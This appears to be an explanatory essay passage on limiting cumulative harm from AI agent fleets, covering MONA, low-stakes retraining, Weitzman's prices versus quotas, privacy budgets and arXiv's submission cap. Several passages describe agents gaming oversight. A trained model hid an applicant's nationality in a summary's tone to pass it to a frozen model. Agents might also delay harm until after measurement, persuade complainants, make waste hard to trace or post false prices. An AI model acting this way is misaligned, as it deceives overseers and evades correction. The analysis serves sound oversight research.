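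MONA protects against plans whose steps are useful only in combination. Harm can accumulate without such a plan, because each step looks good by itself and the agents repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable damage, but every rinsing episode meets that condition.

Critics object that it is much harder to predict which actions will turn out well than to recognize a good outcome afterward. Defenders reply that when the effects take decades, somebody has to predict them anyway. Critics also point out that for any approval function, there is a reward function that makes the same policy best over a long horizon:

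reward = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in the next state)

where M is the approval for an action and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. If the two can favor the same behavior, short-horizon training doesn't by itself rule out long-term plans. The main defense is that errors matter less with approval. A small mistake in a long-horizon reward can make a disastrous plan worthwhile, while a small mistake in approval usually leads to one slightly bad action.

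That defense is weak for cumulative harm, because the agents repeat the slightly bad action. If the overseer estimates the damage at half its true level, each approval near the best total is off by only about 0.75, but together these errors again wipe out the entire net benefit.

An overseer could correct such errors by waiting to see the outcome before giving approval, but Farquhar and colleagues found that this can bring the tricks back. In the loan setting, they had a frozen model finish the episode and based approval on the score of its decision. The model being trained learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary.

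MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent has no long-term goals. In *MONA*, their blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge a concern from discussions with critics such as Richard Ngo. An agent might reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits its later selves to them, even though training gives it no incentive to do so.

### Retraining on harm that has appeared

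If nobody can forecast the total harm, the developer can deploy the agents, measure the harm they do and retrain. Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* says this should work when stakes are low, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. An agent that behaves badly after conditions change will then adapt before it does serious damage.

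Christiano's target is a total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved agent, of no more than about

ρ × k × √T

where ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can change the outcome, k is how many decisions pass before training can respond, and T is the number of decisions in all. With ρ at 1 and k at 1,000, this comes to about 1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.1 over 100 million. Christiano can prove this kind of bound only for simpler learning problems than training a neural network, but expects something similar to hold there.

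A larger fleet makes the bound worse. If a developer runs 100 times as many copies over the same months, T and k both rise a hundredfold, k because the copies make more decisions between updates. The allowed shortfall per decision then grows tenfold. A shopping agent that handles two million tasks a day and is updated once a month makes 60 million decisions between updates.

The harm must also be reversible. In the pond that clears a tenth of its waste each day, 90% of any excess is gone after about three weeks, so a late correction still works. In the lake that can absorb only 999 units, 100 discharges a day kill the fish on the tenth day, though each discharge up to then looked like a low-stakes decision. An update every two weeks comes too late to prevent this.

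Someone must also notice the harm. Christiano concedes that developers can't calculate the true value of every decision, because some effects take years to appear, and would settle for an agent that does as well in expectation as a good one. He also warns that a world where no single decision matters much could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces," none of which people understand. A later commenter on the essay thinks existing techniques essentially solve the low-stakes problem. That may be true of harms that show up between updates, but better training techniques don't detect harms that nobody measures.

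Even a good measurement may include damage from other operators. If the developer's agents cause 60% of the waste and retraining charges them for all of it, they will turn down tasks worth doing. If it charges them only for damage that investigators can trace to them, they have a reason to make their waste hard to trace.

The way the developer uses the measurements determines which long-horizon incentives return. If the developer waits 60 days and then subtracts the harm from each episode's reward, the incentivized episode becomes 60 days long. An agent can then gain by delaying the harm until day 61 or by persuading the anglers not to complain. The developer could instead use the measurements only to set the price or the overseer's forecast for the next batch. No action's reward would then depend on its own later effects, so most of the long-horizon incentive would disappear. Some could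 return through selection, as in Krueger and colleagues' population-based training, if the developer keeps the version of the agent with the least measured harm.

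## When do quotas, prices and rate limits work better than penalties in training?

Retraining on measured harm changes only one developer's agents. A lake authority can limit discharge from every factory on the shore, whoever built the agents there. A quota caps the total discharge, a price charges for each unit, and a rate limit caps the units per day or month.

| | Penalty in training | Limit set by the environment |
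|---|---|---|
| Who can know the total | The developer, for its own agents | Whoever controls the resource, for all users |
| Who has to comply | One developer's models | Everyone who uses the resource |
| How fast it can change | After retraining | Sometimes within a day |
| If the number is wrong | Every copy repeats the error until someone retrains it | Every user faces the error until someone changes the limit |
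| How agents get around it | Hiding harm from the meter | Using more accounts, or another way in |

A limit works only if someone controls access. The lake authority can meter each outlet and lock a valve, but nobody controls access to the disks of a million different companies. A penalty in training suits the temporary files an agent leaves on those disks, because one change to the weights affects the agent's behavior at every company.

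The right kind of limit depends on how the stock recovers. In the pond that clears a tenth of its waste each day, a rate limit of 5 units a day keeps the stock from rising above 50. In the irrigation tank that doesn't refill, a rate limit only postpones the day the water runs out, so the farm needs a quota. At the benefits office, a rate limit can hide the backlog. If the office accepts only 9 of the 9.9 applications that arrive each day, the average wait for accepted applications stays at about a day, but after a month 27 people have no place in the queue.

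Users can evade a per-user limit by opening many accounts. If a website allows 40 pages per user, a company with 1,000 accounts can load 40,000. Extra accounts don't get around a flat price per page, because 40,000 pages cost the same from one account or a thousand. A quota on total pages also still limits the load, although the company with the most accounts may take most of it. A per-user limit works only if the website can tell which accounts belong to the same user. With agents, it also has to decide whether the user is the instance, the person who started it, or the company that runs it.

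### Weitzman's formula

If the authority knew exactly what every task was worth and how much damage it did, it could reach the same result with a price or a quota. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which works better when it has to choose one number in advance and may be wrong. The answer, for curves that are roughly quadratic near the best quantity, is

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

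Δ (delta) is the expected advantage of the price over the quota, and σ (sigma) is the typical error in the authority's estimate of marginal cost. The formula describes something desirable, which at the lake is clean water. Its benefit is the damage avoided and its cost is the value of the tasks given up. B″ (a negative number) and C″ measure how quickly the marginal benefit falls and the marginal cost rises. Let v be how much the value of the next task falls with each task that runs, and d how much marginal damage rises. Then the formula becomes

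Δ = σ² × (v − d) / (2v²)

The price is better if v is larger than d, and the quota is better if d is larger. A quota fixes the number of tasks, while a price lets the number change when the authority has misjudged their value. This flexibility helps when damage rises slowly but does harm when it rises fast.

Suppose again that the values of the 2,000 rinsing tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 3. Then v is 0.0015 and d is 0.002. The best number of tasks is about 857, and the authority can aim for it by setting either a quota of 857 or a price of 1.714. But suppose the tasks are equally likely to all be worth 0.3 more than expected or all be worth 0.3 less.

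| | Quota of 857 | Price of 1.714 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks run if worth 0.3 more | 857 | 1,057 | 943 |
| Net result | 1,543 | 1,533 | 1,556 |
| Tasks run if worth 0.3 less | 857 | 657 | 771 |
| Net result | 1,029 | 1,019 | 1,041 |

The quota does better than the price by 10 in both cases, as the formula predicts, provided the most valuable tasks get the places under the quota. If each discharge instead did 1.714 of damage regardless of the total, the price would be right every time, and the quota would do worse by 30.

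Uncertainty about the damage doesn't affect the choice between a price and a quota, because it hurts both equally. The exception is when tasks are worth most at the times when they do the most damage. Agents facing a price then keep going just when they should stop, which favors the quota.

### Identical copies

In the original example, every rinsing episode is worth 1.5 no matter how many tasks have been done, so v is zero and the quota's advantage in the formula grows without limit. The real loss is limited because there are only 2,000 tasks. At a price of exactly 1.5, running an episode is worth the same as standing idle, so the whole fleet may run or stop. A quota of 750 keeps the fleet at the best total.

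The quota also loses little when the estimated value of an episode is wrong. If each episode is worth only 1.4, a quota of 750 still brings 487.5, compared with 490 for the best possible quota. A price of 1.5 would bring nothing, because no agent would run. Weitzman concluded that planners who don't know the curves well may often prefer quotas, because quotas are better at preventing very bad mistakes.

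A price that rises with the total, like the marginal charge, would also stop the fleet at 750. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, notes a more general result by Kaplow and Shavell that a sufficiently flexible price schedule can outperform a quota. At the lake, such a schedule requires a current reading of everyone's discharges. Regulators often want to charge each firm based only on its own actions, even though the damage depends on every firm's actions. Weitzman discusses this difficulty in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*.

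Prices do better when there are many different users. For n similar companies, each with its own fixed quota, Weitzman's formula becomes

Δ = σ² / (2v²) × [v − d × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the authority's errors about different companies. Suppose 20 companies share the rinsing tasks. A price lets each company run more tasks when its own are worth more, which gains 30 in all. If the authority misjudges all the companies in the same direction, the total discharge also swings by 200 units, which adds 40 of damage on average. This is the 10-unit loss from before. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel in the lake and add only 2 of damage, so the price wins by 28.

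With 20 companies, a quota and a price work equally well at a correlation of about 0.74. Copies of one model doing the same job are likely to be above that, and so to behave almost like a single producer. But the correlation must be in the value of the tasks, so a price could still work better for one model serving 20 unrelated businesses. Quotas can also recover most of the loss if companies may sell unused places to one another. When task values are independent, this trading gains 28.5, which puts the quota slightly ahead again.

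A developer that owns the whole fleet of agents may not need a price. Weitzman observed that private companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting each division maximize its profit. Ford and General Motors had tried this on a small scale and given it up. This doesn't prove that internal prices work badly, since companies may exist partly because some activities are hard to coordinate through prices.

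### When prices win

Carbon dioxide emissions suit a price because each ton does nearly the same damage as the one before, so d is close to zero. A fixed quota would stop valuable tasks in a busy year and have no effect in a quiet one.

Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe a later result of Weitzman's that taxes beat tradable quotas in fisheries when managers don't know how many young fish will join the stock. On the lake in the fishing example, a boat catches 1% of the stock at a cost of 0.2 tons, so each ton caught costs 20/S tons when the stock is S. If the authority taxes away half the catch, fishing stops being profitable once the stock falls to 40 tons. The boats take 10 tons in a year that starts with 50 and 5 tons in a bad year that starts with 45, leaving 40 both times. A quota of 10 tons would leave only 35 in the bad year.

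The tax works without a new measurement because fish get harder to catch as they get scarcer. Rinsing doesn't get harder as a lake gets dirtier, so under a fixed tax on waste, it doesn't automatically slow down as pollution builds up.

A single price can also fail because users differ in how much harm they do. Kang studies a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not whether the users who want the good most cause more or less harm per unit than average. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on each user's consumption, even when the regulator could set any schedule of prices.

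Suppose four out of five page loads on an archive's website come from shopping agents, which read popular pages that cost almost nothing to serve. The rest come from a bulk crawler, which reads rarely visited pages that cost 1 cent each. If the archive charges the average harm, 0.2 cents per page, it drives away any shopping agent that gains only 0.1 cents per page, while a crawler that gains 0.5 cents pays and continues. By Kang's reasoning, a flat charge at the average harm is best when the regulator knows that the keenest users tend to do less harm per unit.

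The choice between a price and a limit matters less when the authority can keep revising whichever one it sets. Weitzman notes that the comparison would no longer apply if planners could continually adjust the limit and producers responded at once. Software could come close to this by updating a price every minute.

Several authorities may also share one problem. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when they act strategically and their uncertainties are independent, each should still apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits. This determines which kind of limit each should choose, but an authority that counts only the damage in its own jurisdiction will still set the limit too loosely for everyone else.

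### The privacy budget

Data holders have an exact way to limit one kind of cumulative harm. A hospital might let researchers ask statistical questions about its patients, such as how many have diabetes. One answer reveals little about any patient, but many answers together can reveal a lot. Under differential privacy, the hospital adds random noise to each answer so that for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one person's record,

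P(A(x) is in G) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x′) is in G) + δ

A(x) is the answer computed from x, and G is any set of possible answers. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) allows that limit to be exceeded by a very small amount. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, adding a patient's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

By simple addition, 100 queries at ε = 0.1 cost 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the combined guarantee is very weak. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives a less pessimistic formula, known as advanced composition. For k queries, the total is

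ε √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

where δ′ is the extra slack. With a slack of one in a million, 100 queries cost 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. The total is lower because the noise makes some answers reveal less than the worst case, and it is very unlikely that nearly all of them reveal the most. A tighter version in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) gives about 5.8.

The data holder sets a budget and stops answering when it is used up. A budget of 10 covers 100 of these queries under simple addition and 216 under advanced composition. The next researcher gets no answer, even to a question that would be harmless alone.

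The unknown number of runs is a problem here too. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) explains that the usual analyses assume the number of queries is fixed in advance, but a researcher may decide whether to ask another question after seeing the last answer. *PSI (Ψ)* (2016), which describes a system for sharing private data, therefore used a tighter formula only within batches of queries planned together, and simple addition across batches. The 2022 paper showed that a data holder can get the rate of advanced composition even when researchers adapt their questions, if it sets the target for the total beforehand.

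A privacy budget works well because the hospital answers every query itself and can calculate a limit on the harm before it answers, whereas a lake authority has to measure the harm afterward. But the guarantee covers only one data holder. If two hospitals treat the same patient and each uses up a budget of 10, the budgets add up to 20 for that patient, and the hospitals may not realize it. A used budget doesn't refill over time, so someone has to decide which researchers get to run queries.

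### Two papers a month

arXiv, a free online repository where scientists post papers before peer review, introduced a cap on October 1, 2026. Each person may now submit two papers per calendar month and have three submissions active at a time, in every field. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who went well above it. AI removed that limit. Submissions doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out a lasting policy.

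Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more on average per day. The rise isn't surprising, because the cap limits each submitter, not the total. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would produce October's figure.

One month can't show that the cap failed, because the total might have been higher without it. arXiv also wanted to change more than the total. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. The cap could shorten those waits even if the total rises. Figures on waiting times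 and rejections would therefore be a better test than the number of papers, though arXiv's other recent changes would make the cap's effect harder to isolate. Since late 2025, arXiv has restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and announced one-year bans for AI "slop."

The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the person who submits, so large collaborations can get around it by having different co-authors take turns. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them, but a scientist who works alone can't do this.

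Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap now ties the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may get from a question to a result in days, and has to hold back good papers along with bad ones. Because rejected papers also count toward the cap, authors have a reason to send their best work first, but a wrong rejection still uses up one of their submissions.

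SocArXiv, a similar repository for the social sciences, used a blunter limit. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI, regardless of quality, for about three months. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators, leave time to write a policy, and encourage authors to distribute their work elsewhere. Encouraging authors to go elsewhere protects SocArXiv's moderators but may add to the queue at another repository.

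### Fees and caps in public offices

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible cases of flooding. Governments responded explicitly in 56% of them, usually with narrow or nonbinding measures such as guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made it harder to submit in 14, and redesigned part of the service in 13.

Fees, caps and blocks are the fastest to introduce. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation. A Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, which gives them less reason to file in bulk and doesn't charge the homeowner. Based on earlier surges, Schmitz and colleagues think such measures would stop most flooding, but they didn't measure whether the recent responses worked.

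A cap on the number of requests also doesn't limit their length, and a length limit might cut off a claimant with a complicated case.

A fee often deters the people a service exists for. Suppose a $50 fee deters both a company filing speculative objections and a tenant with $30 left until payday. The fee shortens the queue, but it sorts applicants by wealth. Charging the full marginal cost would be worse, because at its busiest the example benefits office would have to charge $19,800 for a claim worth $3,000. Charging for welfare applications is also illegal in many places.

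Schmitz and colleagues prefer to prepare services before a surge. They recommend digital identity systems, which let an office automatically enforce a cap per claimant and fill in details it already has. More than 100 jurisdictions have some version of these systems, though quality varies a lot. People without a working digital identity would need another way to apply, and the surge could then move there. Larger redesigns can take years, so an office that waits for a surge may have only fees and caps available.

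### Crawlers and power grids

A website can charge crawlers money for each page or require proof of work, where the visitor's computer must solve a small puzzle before the page loads. Suppose the small retailer sets a puzzle that takes one second on an ordinary processor. A shopper who views 20 pages a day waits 20 seconds. A company whose agents load 8 million pages a day needs about 2,200 hours of processor time, which costs around $90 at 4 cents an hour.

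That may be too little to stop the company. If the retailer makes the puzzle ten times as hard, the company's cost rises to about $900, but each page then takes a shopper ten seconds to load, and perhaps a minute or more on an old phone. The puzzles also use electricity and earn the retailer nothing. Charging a tenth of a cent per page would bring in $8,000 a day from the same traffic, which could pay for a faster server. But the retailer can bill only the crawlers it recognizes, so a crawler that passes for a shopper's browser pays nothing, while a researcher or small search engine that identifies itself honestly might be unable to afford the price.

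The best way to limit power use on a grid depends on the hour. For most of the year, using one more megawatt does little damage beyond its fuel and emissions, and a price can cover those. On the hottest afternoons, everyone wants power at once and the grid may be close to a blackout, so damage rises steeply with use. Under these conditions, Weitzman's analysis favors a limit on quantity over a price.

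A flexible-use rule is such a limit. A data center gets its connection on the condition that it reduces its demand when the grid is short of power. Halving its consumption for 44 hours a year would cut its annual electricity use by about 0.25%. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that a reduction of that size would free 76 GW of American capacity. A flat charge might not produce the same reduction. For example, a data center that earns $500 from each megawatt-hour has no reason to stop at any hour to avoid a $20 charge.

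The rule is less of a burden for training runs, which can often pause for an hour, than for work where a person is waiting for an answer. It could also move the harm instead of reducing it, if the data center switches to on-site gas turbines that pollute the air nearby.

### An announced price with a quota behind it

A quota needs some way to choose among tasks. If the lake authority lets the first 857 tasks run, their average value is only 1.5. With a price of 1.714, the tasks that run are worth about 2.36 on average. But if the price is set for 2,000 tasks and 4,000 come up, too many will run. The authority can combine the two by charging 1.714 and closing the valves at 1,100 discharges, a limit that the fleet should reach only if the forecast is badly wrong.

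| Net result | Quota of 857, first come | Price of 1.714 | Price, with a quota of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 551 | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Every task worth 0.3 more | 808 | 1,533 | 1,533 |
| Twice as many tasks | 551 | 1,102 | 1,383 |

The quota in the combined design has to be loose. If the authority set it at 857, the valves would close too early when tasks were worth 0.3 more, and the net result would fall from 1,533 to about 1,414. With twice as many tasks, the authority could improve the result further, to at most 1,636, by raising the price during the season.

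Agents benefit from a changing price only if they can read it and respond. A developer could teach them this in single episodes by drawing a random price for each one, showing it to the agent, and subtracting the price times the discharge from its reward. Even a short-sighted agent would learn to turn down tasks worth less than the amount subtracted, and the developer wouldn't have to predict how many other agents will be running.

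Announcing the remaining quota instead would give such an agent no reason to save any of it. If 40 units are left, the agent gains by taking one now, whatever the next task might be worth, so the units again go to whoever comes first.

The authority still has to collect the price and close the valves, because another company's agents may never have learned to respect either. It must also prevent others from changing the announced price. Otherwise, a rival could idle the whole fleet by posting a false price of 3, and an agent could run without paying by posting a price of zero.

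Proposals for controlling agents include some of these parts. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list "budget and breaker" among seven functions of a system for governing what agents may do, and they want that control to operate when an agent acts. A company could use one to limit its own agents' spending or page loads. To protect the lake, the companies around it would have to draw on one shared budget, with a meter that none of them controls.
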